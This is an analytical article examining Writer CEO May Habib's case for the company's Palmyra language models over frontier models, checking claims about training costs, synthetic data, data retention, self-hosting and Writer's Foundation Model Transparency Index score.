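# May Habib's case for Writer's Palmyra models over general-purpose frontier LLMs

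## What does May Habib argue, and against whom?

May Habib, the co-founder and chief executive of Writer, argues that large companies should run their work on models built for business rather than on general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Writer is a San Francisco company that sells AI software to large businesses, including its own family of language models, Palmyra, so Habib has a commercial interest in the question.

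### Habib and Writer

Habib moved to Canada in 1990, when her parents left Lebanon to escape its civil war. Nobody else at home spoke English, so she often had to interpret. According to Observer's *How Writer CEO May Habib Transforms Language Tech Into Enterprise A.I* (2026), she met her co-founder, Waseem AlShikh, in Dubai in 2011, after writing to him on Twitter about his work on machine translation. In 2015 they founded Qordoba, which sold translation software to companies entering new markets.

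Two years later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. They had been working on translation, which put Qordoba close to the breakthrough. Habib recalls in *The future of enterprise AI* (2024), a page on Writer's website, that it was "very, very hard to unsee what we saw". She and AlShikh started Writer in 2020.

Writer's first product was a writing tool for marketing teams. The company now sells a platform for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps toward a goal. Habib said in 2025, on the podcast behind Masters of Scale's *How Writer is helping Fortune 500 companies become AI-forward*, that Writer's agents at Uber sort support requests, judge how urgent they are and draft changes to the documentation, which go live once someone approves them. Investors valued Writer at $1.9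 billion in November 2024. Sheridan (2026) wrote in *This Founder Bet Against the ChatGPT Hype* that Writer had roughly 300 large companies as customers.

### What goes into a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with more parameters is usually more capable and costs more to run.

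Training starts with pretraining, the most expensive stage, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a very broad body of text while the training software corrects its parameters. Post-training then shapes the model for its uses with much less data, such as examples of good answers or practice at operating other software. A company can avoid most of the expense by post-training a model that another developer pretrained, but it then inherits whatever that developer put into pretraining and may have no way to find out what that was.

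Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Customers usually pay for it by the token, so a company that uses it heavily has good reason to watch the price.

The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly keep those models closed. The parameters stay on servers that the lab or a cloud partner controls, and customers send requests there. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run the model on their own machines, but the developer usually doesn't release the training data.

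Palmyra began in February 2023 with three models, which VentureBeat listed as Small (128 million parameters), Base (5 billion) and Large (20 billion). By spring 2024 the general model had 72 billion parameters, and Writer had versions for medicine and finance. Palmyra X 004 followed in October 2024 and X5 in April 2025; Habib has said both have more than 500 billion. In September 2025 Writer presented three small open models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters in *Introducing the Palmyra-mini family* (2025). For X6, the flagship of August 2026, Writer instead post-trained GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026).

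### The case for building models

Habib made the case most directly in *Writer's May Habib*, a March 2025 interview with the technology newsletter Runtime. The interviewer asked why Writer bothered to build its own models when so many companies were already doing so and the models were changing so fast.

Part of her answer was that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had startled the industry that winter with a cheaply trained model, had proved that "you don't need billions of dollars to do this". She estimated that the big developers spent two to three times as much as Writer on graphics processors, not a hundred times as much. She attributed the savings to a more economical model design and to synthetic data, which is training data that a model produces or rewrites.

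Some of Habib's argument was salesmanship, such as her claim to Runtime that "We invented using synthetic data," which is too broad to be right. Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Habib for Masters of Scale, recalled that her former company, Affectiva, had generated artificial people to teach a system to spot drowsy drivers.

Cheap training also supports Habib's argument less than her emphasis on it suggests. It explains how a company that had raised $326 million could be in this business, but it gives customers no particular reason to choose Palmyra. If good models are cheap to train, other companies will train them too, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

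Habib then gave a reason to choose Palmyra, saying that Writer builds its models because "they're the only enterprise grade ones". She didn't define the phrase, but her next remarks partly explain it: Writer knows what is in its training data, and it can decide where a customer's data is kept and for how long. None of these points concerns the quality of the models' answers.

Habib mostly claims that Palmyra matches competing models in quality. In *How Writer CEO May Habib Is Making GenAI Work For the Enterprise*, a spring 2024 podcast episode from the venture capital firm Madrona, she described Palmyra as equal to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, and said a vendor had to be state of the art to compete. A few months earlier, she had told VentureBeat that beyond that threshold, "things like inference and cost matter to enterprises too".

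Habib's argument depends heavily on that threshold. VentureBeat had asked her about a remark by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that the smartest general models beat specialised ones even on the specialists' own subjects. Habib replied that medical models had beaten GPT-4 on a Stanford benchmark, then fell back on the threshold. The second reply is stronger because it lets her grant that a frontier model is more capable and still recommend a cheaper one. But it works best for tasks where extra capability soon stops helping, such as summarising a report. It is harder to apply to agents that have to complete a long process without supervision, and by 2025 agents were Writer's main business.

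### Against the closed frontier models

Habib's complaint about closed models started with their running costs. In early 2024 she told VentureBeat that companies would struggle to justify the cost of running a model like GPT-4 in their own environments, and that AI projects were "actually going to have to make economic sense". She argued that businesses needed smaller models with carefully chosen training data, a view she called contrarian. "A specialized model will be easier to manage and cheaper to run," she said. By 2025 she had dropped the argument for smaller models. On Masters of Scale that year, she said of X 004 and X5, "These are not small models," and credited their low cost to efficient design.

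She also complained that closed models change after customers have built on them. A company builds something on a GPT model, she told VentureBeat, and "two or three months later the prompts don't really work anymore". Companies refine their prompts, the written instructions sent to the model with each request, by trial and error to suit one model's behaviour. Habib blamed distillation, in which a lab trains a smaller model to imitate the large one and serves that instead to cut the cost of running it. In OpenAI's case, she was largely inferring this. She took the limits on how many requests customers could send to one version of GPT-4 as a sign that the company was going to distil it.

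The complaint doesn't depend on the explanation, since any change to a model on the lab's servers can disrupt a customer's prompts, whatever the motive. According to *The future of enterprise AI*, Writer's remedy is to keep new Palmyra models backward-compatible, so that customers see no loss of quality after an upgrade. This is a promise about how a vendor handles upgrades, which a frontier lab could also make.

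Habib told Runtime that Writer could set policies on data residency (where a customer's data is stored) and retention (how long the vendor keeps it) "in a way that the major LLM labs cannot". She had given the reasoning to Madrona a year earlier. The important problems in a large company, she said, involve data that the company does not want to let out of its own cloud, so the model has to run there, and a 72-billion-parameter model was small enough to do so.

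She has since narrowed this claim. On Masters of Scale, she said it had become "table stakes to not train models on folks' data" and that OpenAI no longer trained on data from customers who spent above a certain amount. She still saw a difference in retention, since Writer did not need to keep the data at all and customers could change the setting themselves.

### Against open weights

These objections mostly don't apply to a company that downloads Llama, because its data can stay on its own machines and the model stays the same until the company replaces it. *The future of enterprise AI* nonetheless claims that open-source models, like closed ones, would have made it nearly impossible to meet customers' demands on data retention and residency. The page doesn't explain why, and it is hard to see a reason when the model runs on the customer's own servers.

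Habib's main objection to open-weight models is that nobody outside the developer knows what data they were trained on. "Open source is not really open source, it's open weight," she told Runtime. She asked how Writer could tell a Goldman Sachs or a UnitedHealthcare about its training data "if we don't know what's in the training data." Banks have staff who assess a model before the business relies on it, a process known as model-risk review. These reviewers can't tell from a model's weights, which are several billion numbers, whether the training text included pirated books or private medical records. Speaking at the same conference for This Week in Fintech's *Live from HumanX*, Habib said that Writer could give customers access to its training data, which they weren't getting with Llama.

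This is her hardest argument to answer, because a customer cannot add the missing information later. It applies to closed models too, when the lab keeps its training data secret. It also commits Writer to a high standard, which Habib's statements do not always meet. She said on Masters of Scale that Palmyra models learn from "completely synthetic data". But in the *Writer Transparency Report*, its disclosures to the Stanford research centre CRFM, Writer listed public internet data and licensed data for X5 as well as synthetic data, a discrepancy that would matter to a bank's reviewers.

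The argument also depends on Writer doing its own pretraining. In 2024, Habib told Madrona that the Palmyra models were "not fine-tuned open source" and that Writer had built them from scratch, but that description no longer fits Palmyra X6.

Her second, more practical objection to open weights is the upkeep. She told Runtime that companies had learned that "building, fine tuning, and maintaining LLMs is not their core business". Start-ups that build a product on another company's model can spare customers that work, but she told This Week in Fintech that a vendor that outsources its core technology cannot be sure what it will have to offer in six months, and so cannot be a strategic partner to a large company.

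### What "full stack" means

Habib's answer to both rivals is a "full stack", her term for one vendor supplying the model and everything a company needs around it. In early 2024 she defined the term for VentureBeat as the model plus a built-in retrieval system. On Masters of Scale in 2025, she gave a longer list: LLMs, retrieval, guardrails and an "AI studio". She said Writer had settled on that list in 2023.

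Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets a model answer from a company's own documents without retraining. Typically, software splits the documents into passages and stores each one in a database with a list of numbers representing its meaning. It converts each question into numbers the same way, then adds the passages with the closest numbers to the prompt. Habib told Madrona that this was fine for about a hundred pages but broke down on the large, messy document collections of a real company. She gave the example of a nurse whose question involves a patient's ten-year history, hospital policy, government rules and the manufacturer's information on several drugs. Writer instead uses a separate LLM to build a graph of how the things in the documents relate to one another, and retrieves from that graph.

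Guardrails are checks on the system's output, for instance against a firm's legal obligations or brand guidelines. The studio is the set of tools that engineers and business staff use to build applications together.

Habib argues that the company supplying the rest of the stack should also make the model. She told Madrona that "it's really hard to control an end-user experience" without control of the model, and she named uptime, accuracy and the cost of growth as things Writer did not want to leave to others. That is reasonable, but retrieval and guardrails can work with other companies' models, and Writer's agents already use some. Habib said on Masters of Scale that customers use Google's Gemini to generate images, though 95% of the workload ran on Palmyra. The full stack is a good argument for making one supplier responsible for the whole system, but the case for that supplier building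 its own model depends on the separate claims about cost, stability and data.

### Her case in 2026

Habib's public statements in 2026 are mostly about topics other than Palmyra's advantages over general-purpose models. The shift had begun by late 2025, when Insight Partners, an investor in Writer, interviewed her for *How WRITER is building for the era of AI-native enterprise* (2026). "I think now everyone is full-stack in AI," she told the firm, and she described a sales pitch that had moved on to rebuilding a company's operations around agents.

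In February 2026 she went further in a Fortune article, *The AI leadership reckoning is here*. "This isn't a technology problem," she wrote, arguing that the tools already existed but companies lacked leaders willing to redesign the work. She did not argue there for one kind of model over another. Her talk in Qatar that month had the same theme, judging by the summary from the organiser, Web Summit, *AI isn't failing, organisations are*. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April, she spoke of a "collective panic attack" among the heads of the largest American companies, according to The Star's *‘Stop hiring humans?’ Silicon Valley confronts AI job panic* (2026).

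The older case persisted mainly in what journalists wrote about her. In March, Sheridan described Writer's models as designed specifically for enterprise use and explained why a hospital or bank might hesitate to put sensitive data into a public AI system. In April, Observer still called Palmyra a proprietary family of models built for enterprises.

When X6 came out in August, Writer emphasised the argument about cost, and AlShikh made it. He told SiliconANGLE that companies wanted their use of AI to explode, "but they need costs to flatten". Six weeks later, Habib was on the programme of HumanX's Amsterdam conference with a talk on why most AI tools never get past the pilot stage. HumanX's *Why Most AI Never Makes It Inside* describes the talk as offering advice on selling to large organisations and does not mention Palmyra.

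## How much did the Palmyra models cost to train?

Writer has said it trained Palmyra X 004 for about $700,000 and X5 for about $1 million, but the X5 figure covers only the last step. In its disclosures to Stanford, Writer put the full cost of building X5 at $7–8 million, though some of its other figures for X5 contradict each other. Even the full cost is a tiny fraction of what the frontier labs spend, and the gap is far larger than the "2x to 3x" that Habib has claimed.

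### What the headline figures cover

The $700,000 figure comes from an October 2024 CNBC story, which also ran as NBC Philadelphia's *AI startup Writer, currently fundraising at a $1.9 billion valuation*. Writer told CNBC that the figure covered data and GPUs (graphics processors). CNBC compared it with an estimated $4.6 million for a similarly sized OpenAI model, but named neither the model nor the source of the estimate. It is hard to know what "similarly sized" meant. Habib has put X 004 at more than 500 billion parameters, but OpenAI no longer discloses parameter counts for its largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

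Writer said that training X5 cost "just $1 million in GPUs", in an announcement that Amazon (2025) also published. In SiliconANGLE's *Writer announces Palmyra X5 LLM with 1M-token context window* (2025), Matan-Paul Shetrit, Writer's director of product management, described this as the cost of GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor.

Writer gave enough detail to check the $1 million figure in its answers to Stanford CRFM for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers each year on what they disclose. It said that 512 GPUs had trained X5 for about four weeks, which comes to 344,000 GPU-hours. At $1 million, each GPU-hour cost just under $3. That is a normal rental price. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed $1.50 to $3.00 in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. So $1 million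 is about what Writer would have paid to rent the machines for the final run, which produced the released model.

The full cost also includes earlier experiments. For X5, Writer compared model designs, tried different mixtures of data and abandoned some runs early. It told Stanford CRFM that building the model had cost $7–8 million, of which $6 million went on computing and about $1.5 million on research and development. This total may be incomplete. Writer listed 22 people as working on the model, and $1.5 million would pay them about $68,000 each, so it is unlikely to cover a full year of their salaries.

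Writer spent most of its computing budget before the final run, which is not unusual. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took between 10% and 23% of research computing budgets at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Writer's final run was in the same range, at $1 million out of $6 million, or 17%. The $1 million figure is misleading only when compared with another company's total.

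### How Writer says it saved money

The easiest saving to check comes from X5's mixture-of-experts design. Many of the model's layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Writer reported that X5 has 456 billion parameters but uses only about 50 billion per token.

By a standard estimate, which Writer used in its answers to Stanford CRFM, training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. With 50 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens, that makes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If all 456 billion parameters had been active for every token, the total would have been about nine times as high.

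A model that used all its parameters would probably have been better, so the real saving is less than ninefold. But there is good evidence that mixtures of experts do save on training. MiniMax's paper *MiniMax-01* (2025) compared a conventional model with 7 billion parameters to a mixture of experts with 24 billion, 2 billion of them active. For the same amount of training computation, the mixture of experts did significantly better on several benchmarks.

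MiniMax released the model introduced in its paper with open weights three months before X5. That model also has 456 billion parameters, with 45.9 billion active. Both models can take in a million tokens at once by mixing two kinds of attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens in a text to each other. Writer's *Introducing Palmyra X5* (2025) explains that one kind is the standard method and the other uses less computation, which grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

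Writer told Stanford CRFM that X5 is not derived from any other model, and X5's resemblance to MiniMax's model doesn't disprove that. MiniMax had described the model's design in detail, so Writer could have trained its own model along the same lines. If it did, it would have needed fewer experiments of its own.

Shetrit also credited early stopping, which he described to SiliconANGLE as "stopping training if we don't see returns". He told VentureBeat that the technique went back to research Writer had published in 2023. In that paper, *Becoming self-instruct*, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues trained two of Meta's LLaMA models to follow instructions, using about 410,000 examples. They measured how often a model answered an instruction instead of just continuing the text. The score levelled off after about 8,000 examples, or 2% of the data.

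This result is useful, but it concerns instruction tuning, a part of post-training, and most of the cost is in pretraining. X5 learned from 4 trillion tokens in pretraining and 80 billion in fine-tuning, so the stage the 2023 paper studied accounts for about 2% of the text. Writer may well apply a similar rule to pretraining, though the 2023 experiments didn't test that. When it released X 004, Writer said that early stopping had let the model become proficient with a small percentage of the data used for other frontier models.

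X5 was trained on 4 trillion tokens, fewer than the tens of trillions that Stanford HAI reports for leading models. Training on less text lowers the cost in direct proportion, whatever Writer's reason for stopping there.

### Was X5 trained entirely on synthetic data?

Writer's other explanation is synthetic data. AlShikh denied that a model makes up the facts, telling CNBC that Writer takes "real, factual data" and converts it into a clearer and cleaner structure for training. For X 004, a separate in-house model called Instruct-Adapt-X converted the data.

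Some evidence suggests that using synthetic data makes training cheaper. Stanford HAI cites research in which mixing synthetic and real data made training five to ten times faster, although the resulting models were no better than those trained on real data. Training on synthetic data alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks, but has not produced the same gains in large general-purpose models.

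It would therefore be remarkable if X5 had been trained entirely on synthetic data, as Shetrit told SiliconANGLE, but Writer's answers to Stanford CRFM make this very doubtful. Writer listed web and licensed data as sources and said the model learned general language through "high-volume ingestion from filtered web crawls." It also said the synthetic data was mainly for fine-tuning, the stage that used 2% of the text.

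The two accounts could both be true if Writer's model rewrote all the web and licensed text before training, making everything synthetic in AlShikh's sense. But Writer says it processed its data by filtering, removing duplicates, standardising formats and removing personal details, and doesn't mention rewriting by a model. Rewriting would also have been expensive. Producing a token takes about a third of the computation of training on one, so a model of X5's size would have needed about a third of the final run's computation to rewrite 4 trillion tokens. A smaller model could have done it for less, but the $1 million for the final run would not have covered the rewriting.

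Habib's claim to Runtime that "We invented using synthetic data" is too broad, and earlier work also contradicts it. In December 2022, two months before Writer released the first Palmyra models, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) described in *Self-Instruct* how a language model could produce its own training data. They started with 175 tasks written by people and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write more than 52,000 new instructions, with examples of how to carry them out. After filtering out near-duplicates and invalid examples, they trained GPT-3 on the results. The trained model followed instructions almost as well as a version that OpenAI had trained with human-written data, even though only 54% of a sample of the synthetic examples were fully valid.

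Writer's researchers cited this work in their 2023 paper. Writer may have been experimenting privately before then, but Habib offered no evidence. The method also doesn't give Writer a unique advantage today, since NBC Philadelphia mentions that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI use it too.

### Figures that don't fit together

The final training run that Writer described to Stanford CRFM is implausibly fast. Dividing 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations by Writer's rounded figure of 340,000 GPU-hours gives about 980 trillion operations per second for each GPU. The theoretical peak of an Nvidia H100 is 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training, so the GPUs would have had to run at 99% of their peak for four weeks.

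Real training runs fall far short of that because processors spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% of the peak for pretraining. By their figures, training in 8-bit arithmetic would raise the peak to about 1,500 trillion operations, but X5 would still have needed 65% of it.

It isn't clear which GPUs Writer used. Writer told Stanford in one answer that the cluster was a mix of A100s and H100s, and in the next that it consisted of 512 H100s. The older A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so including any would make the problem worse. In AWS's *WRITER scales distributed AI model training using Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, AlShikh says that Writer trains Palmyra models on H200s. H200s have more memory than H100s but the same peak speed.

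At least one of these figures must be wrong or describe something other than the whole run. If the model was trained on 4 trillion tokens, the run would have taken 1 to 2.2 million GPU-hours at 15% to 35% of peak speed. The same 512 GPUs would have needed 11 to 26 weeks, and renting them would have cost about $1.4 million to $6.7 million. If the run took four weeks, the GPUs could have processed only 0.6 to 1.4 trillion tokens at those speeds.

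The total has a similar problem. Writer reported 3 × 10²⁵ operations including experiments, 25 times as many as in the final run, but its $6 million computing bill was only six times the final run's. At $3 an hour, $6 million buys 2 million GPU-hours. To do that many operations in that time, each GPU would have had to run at four times its peak speed. Even at $1.50 an hour, it would have had to run at twice its peak.

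An error of a factor of ten would explain this. With a total of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, $6 million would imply that the hardware ran at 21% to 42% of its peak speed, which is believable. The final run would also make up 40% of the total, the same share of computing that Writer said it allocated to pretraining. This is a guess, but if it's right, the final run probably cost closer to $2.4 million than $1 million.

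### "2x to 3x"

None of these corrections rescues the ratio for GPU spending that Habib gave Runtime in March 2025, a month before X5 came out.

For final runs, the closest comparison in time is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to TechSpot. That is tens of times Writer's figure for X5. The ratio could fall to single digits if X5's final run cost $6.7 million, the top of the range above, but then Writer's headline figure would be badly wrong. The gap is much larger for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released that July. Epoch AI estimates that training it cost $490 million and used 246 million GPU-hours, about 700 times as many as Writer reported for X5.

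Grok 4 was expensive even for a frontier lab. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this figure includes post-training. The limit is about 80 times the compute used in X5's final run, and many of the Claude models used considerably less. Better methods have clearly made good models cheaper to train, but for the frontier labs as well as for Writer.

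The totals are further apart. The table sets Writer's figures for X5 beside the estimates by Denain and Wu.

| Company | Final runs | All research computing | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | $1 million | $6 million | X5 only |
| Z.ai | about $27 million | $216 million | mid-2024 to mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | about $32 million | $141 million | late 2024 to late 2025 |
| OpenAI | about $500 million | about $5 billion | 2024 |

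The comparison is a little unfair to Habib, because the other rows cover all of a company's models over a year and Writer trained models besides X5. But even if Writer had spent all the $326 million it had raised on GPUs, OpenAI's research computing for 2024 alone would have cost 15 times as much. Anthropic, a much smaller company in 2023, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure that year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though this includes the cost of serving customers.

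Habib said the labs' money was really going to "data and data labeling". The available breakdowns don't support that as the main explanation. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of development costs to hardware and 29–49% to research staff. The study didn't count data separately, so it can't show how much the labs spent on it, but a hardware bill in the billions is enough to rule out her ratio.

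The true gap in training cost is larger than Habib claimed. This makes Writer look more frugal, but it also makes her other claim, that Palmyra keeps pace with frontier models, harder to believe.

### What DeepSeek proved

DeepSeek was Habib's best evidence that a small company can keep up without spending billions. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train and cost about $5.5 million. That was eight times the GPU-hours Writer reported for X5, but still very little for a model of V3's quality. Epoch AI says DeepSeek came close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks, with a fraction of the training compute.

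The $5.5 million, like Writer's $1 million, excludes all spending before the final training run. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. Not all of this went toward building models, because DeepSeek shared the servers with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, which also used them for trading. Still, DeepSeek had access to $1.6 billion of servers, so it is a poor example of a company building models without billions of dollars.

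DeepSeek supports the narrower point that one competitive training run can cost millions rather than hundreds of millions once a developer knows what to do. Denain and Wu explain why this should favour companies behind the frontier, which can read published research, imitate methods that have already worked and train on the output of stronger models, and so skip many of the experiments that the leaders had to pay for. The evidence that followers save money this way is mixed. MiniMax spent a larger share of its computing budget on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's.

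## Do Palmyra models give companies more control, privacy and transparency?

Low training costs help Writer more than its customers, but Habib also offers customers control over the model, privacy for their data and knowledge of what went into training. By 2025 the frontier labs had matched most of Writer's promises on privacy. Writer discloses far more than the labs do about how it built Palmyra X5, but it withholds much of what a bank would want to know about the training data.

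### Why prompts stop working

Habib told VentureBeat in early 2024 that when prompts written for GPT models stopped working, it was because OpenAI had distilled the model to save on serving costs.

Distillation could have this effect, because the smaller model, trained to imitate the original, usually performs almost as well on common requests but worse on unusual ones. A company's prompt may well be unusual, since it can run to several pages and depend on how the old model happened to handle one instruction. Quantization, a milder way to save money, keeps the same model but rounds its parameters to use less memory, and most answers hardly change.

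Habib had little evidence that OpenAI was quietly swapping models. She named two models, GPT-4 (0613) and GPT-4 Turbo. The first is the version dated 13 June 2023. OpenAI sells dated versions so that customers can stay on one while it points the undated name to newer models, and it was still selling the June 2023 version in 2025. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that this version never changed, but customers who wanted stability could at least request it. Habib dismissed GPT-4 Turbo as "just a preview", but OpenAI had labelled it a preview itself, which warned customers not to rely on it long term.

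The simplest explanation is that many of these customers used an undated model name or a preview, and OpenAI openly replaced the model behind it. If so, a dated version would have protected them without a change of vendor.

Writer's own arrangements are good. It told Stanford CRFM in 2025 that it served X5 at 16-bit precision on every channel, so it wasn't quantizing the model, though it didn't commit to continuing this. It also promised at least three months' notice before deprecating a model and at least six before ending support. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI's notice varied from three months for the GPT-4.5 preview to a year for a long-text version of GPT-4. A guaranteed six months is useful to a bank, where staff may need to retest and reapprove every system that uses the model.

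### Running the model in the customer's own cloud

Under any of these policies, the vendor still decides when to retire a model. A company that runs the model on its own machines can decide for itself, and this was the stronger part of Habib's case in 2024. In First Round Review's *Scaling and selling AI products for enterprise*, she said the weaknesses of building on "black box access" to a model were becoming clear. She told Madrona that Writer had spent 18 months making its platform work in clouds that customers manage themselves.

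Palmyra has since become much harder to host. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the 72-billion-parameter model of 2024 needed 144 gigabytes of memory for its weights, which fits on two Nvidia H100s. X5 has 456 billion parameters, so its weights need 912 gigabytes, or at least 12 H100s. Its mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce this, because the machines have to hold all the experts in memory even though each token uses only a few. Quantizing X5 to 8 bits would halve the memory and fit it onto a standard server with eight H100s, but the customer would have to accept the kind of change that Writer avoids.

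Writer also keeps X5's weights closed. In 2023 it let anyone download and adapt the two smaller Palmyra models, according to *Palmyra LLMs empower secure, enterprise-grade generative AI for business* (Weaver, 2023). A company that hosts X5 presumably can't keep it after leaving Writer, as it could with a downloaded model, so it has less control than it would have with another provider's open-weight model.

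When Habib talks about control, she often means Writer's control over its own technology. "Control was just a really big part of it," she said of the decision to own the whole stack, according to Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks*, because she could hardly bear to let down Vanguard or Prudential because of a competitor. But a bank that builds on Palmyra depends on Writer much as Writer would have depended on OpenAI. Buying from Writer usefully removes one company from the chain, but a bank that fully shared Habib's worry would run an open-weight model itself.

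### What happens to customers' data

When Writer launched Palmyra in March 2023, Habib said that business leaders didn't want their data to be "fodder for someone else's foundation model", including Writer's. The company still promises not to train on what customers put into its models or get out of them. It told Stanford CRFM that its services agreement includes this promise, so customers can hold the company to it.

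This set Writer apart less than the launch suggested. One day before Weaver's post, OpenAI announced that it would stop training on data sent through its API, the interface that connects a company's software to the model, unless the customer opted in. By 2025 Anthropic's and Google Cloud's business terms also ruled out training on customers' data without permission. The labs still train on some conversations from their consumer apps, so an employee who pastes a contract into a personal ChatGPT account creates a risk whichever model the employer has bought.

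Data retention is a better argument for Writer. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API data for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and customers needed its approval for zero retention. That May, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve data it would normally have deleted. The order covered ordinary API customers but not those with zero retention. If Writer can operate without keeping any data, as Habib says, its customers could avoid having their data preserved this way without making a special request.

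When Stanford CRFM asked for Writer's data retention policy, Writer gave a poor written answer: "The model does not retain any user data." That is true of almost any language model, since answering a request doesn't change the parameters, but customers need to know what the software around the model keeps. In the same answers, Writer said that its customers' usage is "authenticated and logged", that a team reviews anonymised copies of outputs that users flag, and that its staff sometimes get temporary access to a customer's system to help set up agents. These practices are ordinary for business software, but they mean a customer should check its contract for the retention terms.

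Cloud providers have narrowed the difference between Palmyra and frontier models in where a company's data goes. Writer sells X5 through its own API and through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon runs models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. A company that chooses X5 over Claude on Bedrock gets much the same encryption and access controls, because Amazon provides them. OpenAI's models have long been available through Microsoft's Azure, but Habib told First Round Review that companies disliked the lock-in that came with it. That was a fair objection to OpenAI in early 2024, but it is weaker against Claude, which several clouds offer.

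In the same interview, Habib said a company should simply use GPT-4 if the task needs none of the company's data, isn't medical or financial, and doesn't have to run on the company's premises. The frontier labs' business terms have since made the first two conditions much less important. The third still favours Writer over OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google began offering Gemini on hardware in customers' own data centres in 2025, and open-weight models can run there too.

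### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best independent evidence for Habib's claim that Writer is more open about its models. It scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing and labour used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what the developer does about misuse.

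The researchers asked companies to report on their own flagship models. Seven did, including Writer, IBM and OpenAI. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers wrote the reports from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

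The average final score was about 41. Writer came second with 72, up from 56 the year before. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs (an Israeli developer that also sells to businesses), averaged 78. The table shows each company's total score and the share of points it earned on four of the topics.

| Company | Total score | Acquiring data | Properties of the data | Computing | Risks |
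|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% | 22% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Most of Writer's lead over Anthropic comes from the 34 indicators on building the model, where Writer scored 24 and Anthropic scored 3. On the other 66, Writer led by only 48 to 43. Nine of Writer's 24 points were for computing and its environmental effects, which matter less to a bank's reviewers than the data does.

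### How far to trust the score

Companies that took part in the index by writing their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote, partly because companies can disclose information that outsiders can't find. Wan and colleagues also found signs that the companies that took part were more open to begin with. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or terms of use, these companies averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the rest.

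Whether a company wrote its own report probably doesn't explain much of Writer's lead over the frontier labs. OpenAI wrote its own and still scored 35. Anthropic didn't, but it told the researchers that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Writing its own report wouldn't have gained it those points unless it had also decided to disclose that information.

A company can also earn points by admitting that it has nothing to disclose. Writer earned about ten of its 72 points this way. It got points for saying that it had no bug bounty, no watermark on its outputs and no programme to give researchers access, and that it didn't know how its data suppliers treat their workers. Wan and colleagues list Writer among five companies that give researchers free credits, although Writer had told them it had no such programme.

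The oddest case is usage data, where Writer scored 100%, the highest of any company. Four of its five answers said in effect that it had no information or wasn't disclosing any, and the fifth was the sentence about the model not retaining data. Such answers earn credit because a developer that sells through other companies may not know how people use its model, and admitting this is more helpful than leaving the answer blank. Even without the ten points, Writer would have scored 62, well ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI.

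The researchers also scored companies on whether they had answered, and did not audit the answers. Writer got full marks for its computing figures even though they contradict each other.

### What Writer left out

Habib's argument depends on the training data, and Writer's disclosures about it are uneven. Writer told Stanford CRFM how much text X5 was trained on, how it processed that text, and that 82% of the text was in English. It earned 12 of the 20 indicators on data.

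Most of the eight it missed would have helped show which texts the model learned from. Writer didn't name the public datasets it used, the program that collected its web pages, or the companies that licensed data to it. It also didn't say how the data divides between subjects such as news, code and finance.

Reviewers at a bank or hospital would be particularly interested in one of Writer's public answers, which listed "financial reports, healthcare records, and legal filings" from unnamed business partners among its sources of human-written data. Writer said that software had removed patients' details and other identifiers, and that people had checked the software's accuracy, but it gave no error rate. The records may be lawful and properly anonymised, but a customer relying on the public answers has to trust Writer about that, much as it would have to trust OpenAI.

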